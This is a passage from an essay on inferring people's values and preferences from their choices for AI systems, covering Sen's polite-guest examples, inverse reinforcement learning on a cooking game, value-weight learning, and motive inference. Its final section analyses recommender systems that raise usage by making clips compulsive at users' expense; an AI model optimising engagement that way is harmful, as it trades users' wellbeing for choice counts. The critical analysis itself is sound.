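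A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient before anyone can resolve contradictions in the patient's earlier survey answers. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor adjust the answers until they fit a usable model, a process they call regularisation. They compare it to a model of unemployment that assigns every job seeker one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to classify them somewhat arbitrarily. This is acceptable as long as nobody claims that the classification shows where those people really live.

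Better data could settle part of this dispute. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she tends to take the first title, then keeps shuffling the list for a few months. If she settles on one programme wherever it appears, and says that she used to pick without looking, the engineer has good reason to treat the old pattern as a mistake. If she still takes whatever comes first, and doesn't mind, the engineer can use data from more evenings to measure the effect of the order more precisely, but not to learn which programme she prefers. The engineer can still average over the different orders to get a score for each programme, but should treat those scores as the doctor treats the tidied survey.

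## Does a choice show respect or a cultural commitment?

When Ruth takes whichever programme comes first on the screen, her choice depends on something she may not care about. Good manners can also make a choice depend on the menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who would like the one apple left in the fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

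Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference. She picks nothing over the apple, then picks the same apple over nothing when a second one is beside it. Yet anyone who knows table manners can see that she is behaving sensibly. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

### Learning from the last apple

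Suppose Ruth is the guest, and a learning system has records of many such dinners. When the basket holds one apple, she takes nothing 90% of the time. When it holds two, she takes nothing 10% of the time and each apple 45% of the time, because she has no favourite between them.

Under the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, the utility of an apple minus the utility of nothing is the logarithm of the odds between them:

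$$\text{one apple: }\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx-2.20\qquad\qquad\text{two apples: }\ln\frac{0.45}{0.10}\approx 1.50$$

The first figure implies that Ruth would rather have nothing, and the second implies that she would rather have an apple. No single number fits both, because the rule keeps the odds between two options fixed when the menu grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. But adding the second apple multiplies the odds that Ruth takes the first apple rather than nothing by about forty.

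If the system has seen equally many dinners of each kind and can use only one number, −0.35 makes the data most probable. With that number, the system predicts that Ruth will take an apple 41% of the time from a basket of one and 59% of the time from a basket of two. Ruth reliably follows a rule, but the system would describe her as someone who hardly cares about apples and picks almost at random.

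The engineer can fix this by adding a feature L, which is 1 if the apple is the last one and 0 otherwise:

$$u(\text{apple})-u(\text{nothing})=1.50-3.70\,L$$

The formula fits both kinds of dinner exactly, but only because two numbers can always fit two frequencies. It also predicts that Ruth will take nothing from a basket of three apples only about 7% of the time. If she took nothing 40% of the time, the engineer would have picked the wrong feature.

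The figure of 3.70 measures how much being the last one counts against an apple, but not why it does. Ruth may leave the last apple because she respects the other guests, or because she is afraid they will gossip about her. Or she may just dislike last pieces, perhaps because she assumes everyone else has rejected them.

Menus often carry information of this last kind. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The extra option changes what the person believes about the acquaintance, so we can explain the choice without supposing a rule against having tea when cocaine is on offer.

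### When the guest eats alone

The three explanations of Ruth's choice about the apple predict different behaviour when nobody is watching, but the predictions also depend on why nobody is watching. In one test, Ruth is alone in her host's kitchen with the last apple. Other guests who come in later may want it, but they could never find out who took it. In the other test, she is at home with the last apple, and nobody else wants it. The table shows how often she would be expected to take the apple if the penalty of 3.70 applies either in full or not at all.

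| Why she leaves it | At the dinner table | In the host's kitchen | In her own kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the other guests | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Fear of gossip | 10% | 82% | 82% |
| Dislike of last pieces | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ruth's choices in the two kitchens can separate these motives, though her choices at dinner alone can't. They can also reveal a mixture. If respect and fear of gossip each account for half the penalty, Ruth should take the apple from her host's kitchen about 41% of the time. All of this depends on what she believes. If she suspects that her host counts the apples, the first kitchen is no different from the dinner table.

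Other tests could separate respect from kindness. A kind guest leaves the apple so that somebody else can enjoy it. If Ruth knows that everyone else at the table hates apples, she has no reason to leave this one out of kindness, though she may still think it bad manners to empty the basket.

Some motives remain inseparable however many situations the system observes. Suppose Ruth feels guilty whenever she does something she considers disrespectful, and at no other time. Let r be the weight she gives to respect itself and g the weight she gives to avoiding guilt. Then

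$$u(\text{last apple})-u(\text{nothing})=1.50-r-g,\qquad r+g=3.70$$

Ruth's respect and guilt rise and fall together, so her choices reveal only their sum, as they did when she split the prize with her colleague. If g is zero, she would leave the apple even if she felt nothing about it. If r is zero, she would happily eat it if she could get rid of the guilt. We might offer her a pill that prevents guilt, but she might feel guilty about taking it. The same difficulty arises if she leaves the apple because she likes to think of herself as considerate. Asking her might help, though people are likely to flatter themselves when they answer.

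Ruth's motive often makes no difference to predicting what happens to the apple, but it matters when an assistant is trying to get her something to eat. If she is being respectful, the assistant could ask whether anyone else wants the apple, and she could take it if they all say no. If she is afraid of gossip, the assistant could bring her the apple discreetly, which a respectful guest would strongly object to. If she dislikes last pieces, neither plan will work, and the assistant should buy more apples.

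### How an action comes to express respect

A system might correctly infer that Ruth acts from respect without capturing what makes leaving an apple respectful. Edelman and colleagues, who propose thick models of value as a target for AI, raise this problem with the examples of bowing and applause. They distinguish rules that regulate an activity from rules that constitute it. A speed limit regulates driving, which people could do without one. The conventions of greeting partly constitute a bow, because without them it would just be someone bending at the waist. Similarly, a shared practice makes clapping after a concert an expression of appreciation, while clapping in a field might be a way to scare off pigeons.

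A preference ranking can put bowing above not bowing, but it can't represent the fact that bowing is how people in a particular culture show respect. Edelman and colleagues think this leads to explanations that fit badly. One is that people get an "intrinsic reward" for following the norm. Another is that a social species shows respect because of the benefits it brings.

Suppose Ruth goes to Tokyo for work, and a system that observes her there gives each bow a reward of 2. This may predict her next bow well, but it doesn't help predict the formal opening and careful thanks that the same respect leads her to write to her host the following week. The reward also implies that a day with forty bows went better for her than a day with ten. Social benefits may explain how such customs arose, but Ruth doesn't need to have any benefit in mind when she bows.

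A defender of preferences could say that Ruth bows because she prefers greeting her host respectfully to greeting him rudely. Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can be extended to cover concern for others, norms and social roles. However, a system can predict a bow from this preference only if it already has the information that bowing is respectful in Tokyo, and Ruth's preferences don't determine which greetings are respectful there.

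The system therefore has to learn about a community as well as about Ruth, and watching what most people do isn't enough. Edelman and colleagues say that a learner must separate norms from merely common practices, such as trends. One clue is how people react to exceptions. Everyone at the dinner may have brought an umbrella and left the last apple, but the guests would resent someone for taking the apple, not for coming without an umbrella.

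The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a more general account of expressive action in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. Someone may love her child, respect a colleague, admire a painting and merely use a kettle. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. Anderson held that an action is rational if it adequately expresses how the person values the people or things concerned, and that people care about results because they care about whoever the results affect.

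Suppose the host throws the apple away after dinner. If Ruth left it to bring about a result, such as another guest eating it, she failed, but if she left it to show consideration for the people at the table, she still succeeded. A reward function that depends only on who ends up with the apple can't represent this success. The engineer could instead reward Ruth for showing consideration, but would then have to specify which actions show it.

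A gesture can also express respect that the person doesn't feel. If Ruth despises her host, her bow is still a respectful greeting, just as a promise made in bad faith is still a promise. A system that knows the custom can therefore tell what her bow conveys to the people in the room. To find out whether she means it, the system needs the kind of evidence that came from comparing the two kitchens in the apple example.

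### Fasting and starving

An action's meaning can also depend on what else the person could have done. Sen (1987) contrasts fasting with starving in *Freedom of Choice*. Suppose Ruth's colleague Karim eats nothing between dawn and sunset during Ramadan, and a neighbour eats nothing during the same hours because he can't afford food. A record of their meals would show no difference, but Karim is fasting and the neighbour is going hungry. An assistant that sent them both lunch would help only the neighbour.

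Sen proposes including the alternatives in the description of what a person does. He writes x/S for choosing x from the menu S. If the menu shrinks to T, the person may still do x, but x/T is a different achievement. For example, someone may prefer fasting to eating normally but have no wish to go without food when none is available. He loses something when eating is no longer an option, even though he would not have chosen it.

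This is the reverse of Kőszegi and Rabin's chocolate bar, which made Ruth worse off just by being available. The chocolate spoils how the apple feels, while the food Karim doesn't eat is part of what makes his day a fast. Both options matter even though nobody chooses them, but a system that removed whatever people never pick would treat both removals as harmless.

Removing options can also change what a person picks. Sen says he might read *The Times* when he is free to read any newspaper or none. If the government allowed only *The Times*, he might refuse to read a newspaper at all. This would violate property α, a standard requirement that whatever someone picks from a menu, he will also pick from any shorter menu that includes it. A system that recorded only his reading would probably infer that he had lost interest in the news, when he might be protesting the ban.

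### How much belongs in the description of an option?

If we describe the options in Sen's way, the newspaper reader is consistent again. *The Times* available alongside its rivals and *The Times* imposed by decree are different options, so he can like one and reject the other.

Unfortunately, the same redescription can make anyone's choices consistent. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and can give no reason for it. We could say that he likes "tea when the alternative is coffee" and dislikes "tea when the alternative is juice". If we describe every drink this way, each option appears on only one menu, and his choices no longer form a loop. A learning system could do the same with Ruth's apples by giving each menu its own set of scores. It would fit her choices at past dinners perfectly, but it could not predict what she would do with a basket of three.

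If the designer uses thin descriptions, in which an apple is just an apple, people who follow norms look inconsistent. But descriptions rich enough to include everything an action might mean can make any behaviour consistent, so we learn nothing from finding that someone's choices are consistent.

Bossert and Suzumura describe the options simply and list the norm's prohibitions separately. Each entry in the list pairs a menu with an option that the norm forbids on that menu. A person's choices are rational, given the norm, if she always picks something at least as good as every other *permitted* option. When the basket holds one apple, Ruth isn't permitted to take it, so we can't tell from her leaving it whether she likes apples. When it holds two, she is permitted to take one, and if she does, we can infer that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing.

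This helps a learner, because it identifies which of Ruth's choices are evidence of her tastes. But Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given. If we could write the list after seeing the choices, we could forbid everything the person didn't pick, and then any record of choices would count as rational.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription: two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple differs from taking one of two apples because only the first leaves nothing for anyone else, and it is rational to care about that. Taking an apple from a blue basket is normally the same as taking one from a green basket. So Ruth is consistent, but a guest whose choices reversed with the colour of the basket would not be, unless there was a good reason to care about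 the colour.

Broome used this point against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Without a limit on redescription, even the rule against loops rules nothing out, and he thought the limit had to come from a judgement about which preferences are rational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) argues that this doesn't defeat the moderate view, because standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a problem captures what is relevant. That may well save the theory, but an engineer who has to write the description still needs to know what is relevant, which the choices don't show.

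Judgements about what it is rational to care about also require knowledge of the culture. In Japan, people avoid standing their chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice because it recalls an offering to the dead. An engineer who didn't know this might see no reason to prefer laying chopsticks down to standing them up. Applying Broome's principle, she would then treat the two as the same option and put the diners' avoidance down to habit. This would remove a cultural commitment from the data before the learning began.

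### Choosing by properties

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) gives the best reply to the dilemma. In its model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to her in a given context. She picks the option whose bundle of relevant properties she ranks highest. A property may belong to the option itself (a yoghurt is low in fat), to the option's relation to the menu (it is the only cherry yoghurt on display), or to the context alone (the shop is playing background music).

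They illustrate the model with another of Sen's guests, who politely never takes the largest piece of cake and always takes the second largest. No ranking of the pieces explains this, because she takes a piece when it is the second largest and leaves the same piece when it is the largest. Her choices do fit a ranking of properties, in which any polite choice ranks above any impolite one and, among polite choices, bigger pieces rank higher.

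The model avoids the dilemma if each property carries over from one context to the next. Suppose that when a box of chocolates is nearly full, Ruth's utility for taking one is 2.5 higher than for taking none. If being the last one lowers utility by 3.70 for chocolates, as it does for apples, the last chocolate has a utility of −1.20 relative to nothing, and she should take it about 23% of the time. If she takes it almost every time, the engineer was wrong about the property or its weight. A system with separate scores for every menu would make no prediction about chocolates, so it could never be wrong in this way.

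Dietrich and List also distinguish two ways in which context can affect a choice. It may change which properties a person cares about, as when something in a shop makes her think about her diet, or she may care about properties that themselves involve the context, such as politeness. They suggest that the first often explains framing effects and the second norm-following, but they don't claim that this always holds. That qualification matters for Ruth, because "first on the screen" and "last in the basket" both describe how an option relates to its menu. The model can represent both habits, but the engineer can't tell from it that one is probably a lapse of attention and the other good manners.

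The model's predictions also depend on the engineer fixing the list of properties in advance. If she can add a property such as "last apple but not last chocolate" after each surprise, the model will again fit any set of choices. She also can't use "polite" as a property until somebody has specified which choices are polite. Suppose Ruth visits a house where leaving food suggests that the guest didn't enjoy it. A system that only tracks whether a piece is the last one will predict that Ruth leaves the apple, while a system that includes both her concern for politeness and the custom of that house will predict that she takes it.

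Similarly, Edelman and colleagues point out that when we question people directly, there are infinitely many comparisons we could ask them to make, so we need some idea of what we are looking for. To find out whether a person values integrity, we might ask whether she would tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keep a promise under pressure. But we would think of those questions only if we already understood what integrity was. The test with the two kitchens also required someone to know that respect depends on there being somebody to respect, but not on being watched.

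So a system can recognize respect in what Ruth does only if it has a concept of respect, knows which actions express it where she is, and has some evidence of what she believes about the other people there. This background need not be hard to get. Etiquette books describe many of the customs, people's reactions to rudeness reveal others, and Ruth can explain a good deal herself. With that background, a few well-chosen observations can be good evidence that she is acting from respect. A system that has only a record of what she ate could learn from years of dinners that she tends to leave the last apple, and still have no reason to connect the apple with her bow in Tokyo.

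## What experiments have recovered about cultural values from behaviour

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained AI agents on how people shared onions in a cooking game, then had the agents decide whether to give money away.

The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible, at 10 points a soup. The player's onions were close to the stove, but the chef in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk a long way to fetch his. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for cooking. The other chef called for help whenever he passed the bridge empty-handed. He was controlled by a computer program, though the players didn't know this.

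In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players 0.14. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (F = 11.81, p < 0.001). But the standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21, were larger than the averages, so the groups overlapped substantially. Based on these figures, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

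### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group. They cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short episodes, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, the player put the onion on the bridge. They represented each moment with 18 numbers. Most gave the player's position and direction, and the rest recorded facts such as whether there was an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands. A small neural network turned the 18 numbers into a reward.

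At each step, this version of the method compares how often people and an agent trained on the current reward function end up in each situation s, and changes the reward r(s) in proportion to the difference:

$$\Delta r(s)\;\propto\;\mu_{\text{people}}(s)-\mu_{\text{agent}}(s)$$

If people stand at the bridge with an onion more often than the agent does, the learner raises the reward for standing there. It repeats this adjustment until the agent behaves much like the people.

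To compare the results, the researchers divided the average reward along a path to the bridge by the average reward along a path to the player's own pot. This "sharing ratio" was higher for the agent trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players. Both ratios fell between those of an agent trained only on episodes of sharing and one trained only on episodes of cooking. Without further training, the order stayed the same in six new kitchens, some of which made helping easier and some harder. Because the ratio compares rewards, it shows that the agents came out in the right order, but not that they gave away onions as often as people did.

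In the test with money, an agent started with 5 units and another player with 2. Both had random expenses, and the agent had a much larger income. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. The researchers translated two features of the cooking game by hand, turning "onions in pot" into "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource". The first feature was worth 1 to both trained agents. The second was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the other trained agent. Both trained agents received a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

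The agent with the higher weight donated more often, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose a donated unit would save the other player from having no money for one step, but might leave the donor with none for one step later. Running out would lower the donor's total reward by 2, because the donor would miss the reward for having money and also receive the penalty. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of running out is below 13.5% for an agent with a weight of 0.27, or below 4% for one with a weight of 0.08.

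The difference in donations therefore follows from the two weights and the decision to treat an onion in the other chef's hands as money in the other player's account. Nobody has checked whether the people would behave the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

### Why did the players help?

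Even if people did behave as predicted, the agents would have learned how often each group gives up points to help, but not why. A player might have passed an onion because the kitchens were unfair, because she felt sorry for the other chef, because the exclamation mark annoyed her, or because she expected a favour in return. The researchers didn't ask players about their beliefs or intentions. They also paid people for taking part, not for delivering soups, so players who helped lost points but no money.

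A later part of the experiment suggests that how much players helped depended partly on how others treated them. In the second round, players moved to the unfavourable kitchen, where the other chef was controlled by a program that either shared its onions or kept them all. Players who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those who received none shared about as much as before. The increase could reflect gratitude, imitation, or a new understanding of the game. In any case, one minute of play changed the behaviour from which the agents had learned a group's "values".

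The difference in sharing between Latino and White players is evidence about two samples of people recruited online, and only weak evidence about Latino or White American culture. Oliveira and colleagues expected Latino players to share more because earlier research had found Latinos in the United States to be more collectivist, but they didn't measure collectivism in these players. Men also made up 48% of the Latino group and 22% of the White group, and men shared more in the first round, an effect twice the size of the difference between the groups. The group difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the groups may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded. The result would be a poor basis for deciding how an assistant should treat any particular person.

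### Learning weights for named values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of named values. They assume that an agent scores each course of action on these values and chooses the one with the highest weighted total. Their method first learns what each value means from pairs of examples. Each pair is labelled with a number for how much better one example serves the value than the other. The method then infers the weights from the agent's behaviour.

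All the agents were simulated, so the researchers knew their true values. In one test, firefighters balanced "professionalism" against "proximity", which meant prioritising saving lives over almost everything else. For example, evacuating people from a severe fire scored well on proximity but might score badly on professionalism. The method recovered the weights given to these two values to within about 0.002, and the resulting value systems correctly ranked more than 99% of new pairs of action sequences.

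The other test used a simplified map of Shanghai's roads. Drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the researchers defined using fuel consumption, a discomfort score for each road, and travel time. The method learned to choose exactly the same routes as the drivers, except when routes tied, but it got some of their values wrong.

| Driver's true weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Weights learned from the routes |
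|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the method gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. On these roads, faster routes also tend to use less fuel, so different weights can lead to the same choices. More observations wouldn't help, because the method already had complete information about the drivers' behaviour.

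The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new motorway is as comfortable as the old road and saves one unit of time, but uses four more units of fuel. The first driver would take it, since it is 0.67 better by her weights. By the learned weights it is about 0.15 worse (0.447 − 4 × 0.148), so an assistant using them would keep her on the old road to save fuel, which she doesn't value.

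Some of the same researchers extended the method to whole groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 firefighters with five sets of value weights and 28 drivers with fourteen. The drivers' values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. For pairs of action sequences, the learning algorithm received each agent's overall preference and its judgement of which sequence was better by each value. The algorithm then searched for a small number of value systems that could represent everyone.

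On pairs kept back for testing, these value systems matched 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8% of the drivers'. The learner learned less accurately what individual values meant to the drivers, matching only about 75% of their judgements about comfort.

Asking about each value separately gives the learner information that the agents' choices alone don't contain. This makes it easier to tell whether someone picked a fast road for its speed or its comfort, but people would have to answer accurately. Both papers also assume that the agents largely agree on what each value means. That may be reasonable for travel time but is much less so for respect, since two people may both value respect highly and disagree about whether it requires finishing the food on one's plate.

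### Inferring motives from payoffs

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, study how people work out each other's motives from choices. Their model starts with a range of possible motives for someone, and after each choice gives more weight to the motives that made the choice likely. In one version, the utility of receiving $\pi_i$ while another person receives $\pi_j$ is

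$$U=V_{ii}\,\pi_i^{\gamma}+V_{ij}\,\pi_j^{\gamma}-\alpha\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,0)^{\gamma}-\beta\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,0)^{\gamma}$$

The first two weights stand for self-interest and altruism. α is "envy", the dislike of having less than the other person, and β is "guilt", the dislike of having more. γ allows large amounts to count more or less than proportionally.

Suppose Ruth can take 3 points and give her partner 3, or take 5 and give him 1. With γ set to 1, the equal split is better for her by

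$$-2V_{ii}+2V_{ij}+4\beta$$

If her self-interest is 0.5, the equal split is better by 0.2 with either an altruism of 0.6 and no guilt, or a guilt of 0.3 and no altruism. Her choice can't separate these two explanations, but another choice can. Suppose she gets 2 points either way and can give her partner 3 or 5. She has less than him in both cases, so guilt (β) plays no part. If she isn't envious, altruism would lead her to give him 5, while guilt alone would leave her indifferent.

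Stanley and colleagues use varied payoffs for this reason. In their simulations, one program chose between payoffs for 24 rounds while another tried to infer its altruism. By the end, the correlation between the inferred and true values was 0.89. They then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer characters with fixed motives, such as selfishness or competitiveness. Their model explained the predictions much better than models that ignored either earlier beliefs or new evidence. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which everyone belongs to one of a few types, such as selfish or altruistic.

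In a second experiment, 73 students took turns making choices and predicting each other's. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people value payoffs and picked one with seven parameters. That formula implied that most of the students cared about a stranger's points but gave their own about nine times as much weight.

These results are good evidence that varied choices can separate some motives. But those motives all concern how many points each player gets, and Stanley and colleagues deliberately set aside norms, intentions, reciprocity and self-image. "Guilt" in their formula means disliking being ahead, for any reason. If Ruth shares equally because she promised to, the model has no parameter for the promise and will probably attribute her choices to guilt or altruism. Its predictions might be right until she plays with someone she has promised nothing.

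### When a price changes the choice

The two papers on value systems also assume that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. A driver who gives safety a weight of 0.8 and comfort a weight of 0.2 will give up one unit of safety for anything over four units of comfort. Many everyday values work roughly like this, but some people believe certain values should never be traded for others.

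Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007) studied "sacred values" in the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians by asking people about compromises over issues that many of them considered sacred. Among those who did, adding money to the offer increased support for violent opposition, while a symbolic concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values reduced it. If people simply gave money a positive weight, adding it should have made the compromise more acceptable.

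A small payment can have a similar effect in ordinary life. Suppose Ruth agrees to drive her elderly neighbour to hospital 80% of the time when he asks as a favour, but only 50% of the time when he offers her £5. Under the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, the favour is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than staying at home, while the paid journey is worth the same as staying at home. A system that attributes the difference to the money will assign £5 a value of −1.39. If it scales that value in proportion to the amount, it will predict that she would almost never drive him for £50, though she might happily treat that as a job.

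The payment seems to change what Ruth is doing, from helping a neighbour to providing a cheap taxi. The engineer could add a feature for whether a journey is paid, but this raises the same redescription problem as the polite guest's last apple, because a model with enough features can fit anything she does.

Gneezy and Rustichini found a comparable effect when Israeli day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness didn't return to its old level when the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had feared something worse than a small fine and learned that they wouldn't face it. The attendance records fit both explanations, so they don't establish that parents ever felt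 obliged to the teachers. They do show that an estimate of how much parents mind being late under one set of rules may not hold under another.

Some people object to surveys that put a price on nature or heritage. Someone asked how much she would pay to save an ancient wood may answer "nothing" because she thinks the wood shouldn't be for sale, or that whoever threatens it should pay. Economists call this a protest answer. Suppose six people each offer £20 and four protest by answering zero. If the analyst counts the zeros, the average is £12, and the protesters appear not to care about the wood. If the analyst drops them, the average is £20, but it represents only the people who were willing to name a price. Neither average reflects the protesters' view. Asking them why they answered zero would reveal it, but the analyst would still have no price to enter for them.

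The same game can also mean different things to different people. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Lee Cronk in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. An agent trained on only one version would have learned the wrong behaviour for the other, however accurately it matched the men's choices in the version it was trained on.

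### Testing for a commitment

One way to test what a system has learned is to give it a survey about values and compare its answers with those of people from a particular culture. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that such tests of language models are unstable. The answers changed with how the questions were presented, and a model's apparent closeness to a culture on some topics poorly predicted its closeness on others. A good score may therefore reflect the format of the questions. Even a stable score would show only which answers the model gives, not whether it could recognise the same value in what people do.

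A better test would use situations in which a commitment and a mere rate of helping predict different behaviour. The cooking game could be adapted for this. Suppose interviews suggest that many players in a community share onions because they think it is wrong to profit from an unfair advantage. The researchers would train a system on the original game and record its predictions for several new versions before anyone played them. The table compares what three kinds of player would do.

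| Change to the game | Player committed to fairness | Player who gives in to requests | Player who passes onions out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chefs have an equally short walk | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing |
| The other chef never asks for help | Keeps sharing | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing |
| The bridge is closed, but the player can give up some of her cooking time | Gives up time | Gives up time if asked | Does nothing |

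New players from the same community would then play these versions, and the researchers would compare each person's behaviour with the system's predictions. They would need to compare individuals because a system could predict the group average correctly while confusing people who care about fairness with those who dislike being asked. The researchers should also offer some players a small payment for each onion they share. If the system predicts that everyone will share more, and the players committed to fairness don't, it has probably modelled their commitment as another preference to be weighed against money.

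The third change is the hardest for a system that has learned only about onions, because nothing in the original recordings connects passing an onion with giving up time. Oliveira and colleagues made this kind of connection by hand for the donation game, but the researchers mustn't do that here. The system could learn the connection from other sources, such as conversations in which people from the community explain what they consider unfair, as long as those sources don't describe the test.

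A system that passed would have learned what these players treat as a reason to help, not just how often they help. It might still be unable to tell whether a player acted from commitment or sympathy, because someone who feels sorry for a disadvantaged chef could also stop sharing when the kitchens became equal. Hiding the other chef and the result of the round from some players would help separate these motives, though it wouldn't rule out guilt.

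## What happens when systems are trained to win choices

In the cooking game, the players had shared or kept their onions before any system learned from them. A recommender system or a chatbot, however, learns from choices that it helps to produce. It changes what it offers Ruth, records how she responds and changes its offer again. Its engineers usually count a change as an improvement if she chooses more of what it offers. But she may choose more because the system serves her better, or because it has found another way to increase her choices.

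### The next clip

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this problem would arise even on a platform whose only goal was to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive side that reacts to whatever is in front of her and a reflective side that thinks ahead.

Suppose Ruth's television assistant starts offering short clips. While she is still interested, a clip is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else. After each clip, there is a probability q that she would still get something out of another, and a probability p that the clip triggers her impulsive side and she starts the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", a word usually used for snacks such as crisps.

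Her session therefore has two parts. While she is still interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v − W from each. After that, she watches another p/(1 − p) clips on impulse and loses W on each. Her expected number of clips, T, and expected net benefit, S, are

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Her reflective side decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if S would be negative. The table shows what happens as the assistant makes its clips harder and harder to stop watching, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

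| Moreishness (p) | Clips per session | Net benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (she stops opening the app) | 0 |

In this case, Ruth uses the system most at the setting that does her no good. An engineer who could see only the middle column would think each change was an improvement until she suddenly quit.

Better clips can have the same effect on usage. If p stays at zero but the clips hold her interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.875, she also watches eight clips on average, and her net benefit is 8 instead of 2. Her average session length doesn't show which change the assistant has made.

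Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that more use is always bad, since clips that hook people may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, then as p rises from zero to a half, Ruth watches more clips and her net benefit rises from 5 to 6. As p rises further, her benefit falls, reaching zero when she watches between 13 and 14 clips. Usage would therefore be a good guide to her benefit only until p reaches a half.

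The model assumes, without evidence from her behaviour, that the reflective side's preferences are Ruth's real ones. Bernheim, who doubts that people judge better when they are calm, would want a reason for this. Even if we grant the assumption, some of her choices are still informative, since she opens the app only when she expects to be no worse off. But she opens it whether she expects a benefit of 5 or almost none, so a designer who counted her visits would learn little about how much they helped her.

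### Evidence from phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that measured how far people's phone use exceeds what they would choose in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants, chosen at random, could also set themselves daily limits. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases they couldn't override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to use their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

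Another randomly assigned treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Use today therefore seems to increase use later. A system that gets Ruth to watch more this week will probably also lead her to choose its programmes more often next week, even if they are no better.

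Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on assumptions such as a straight-line relation between use and its price. It also comes from volunteers studied early in the coronavirus pandemic.

A later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), reports several less bleak results. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to phone use for 22% of people, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly by improving concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance, and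 neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

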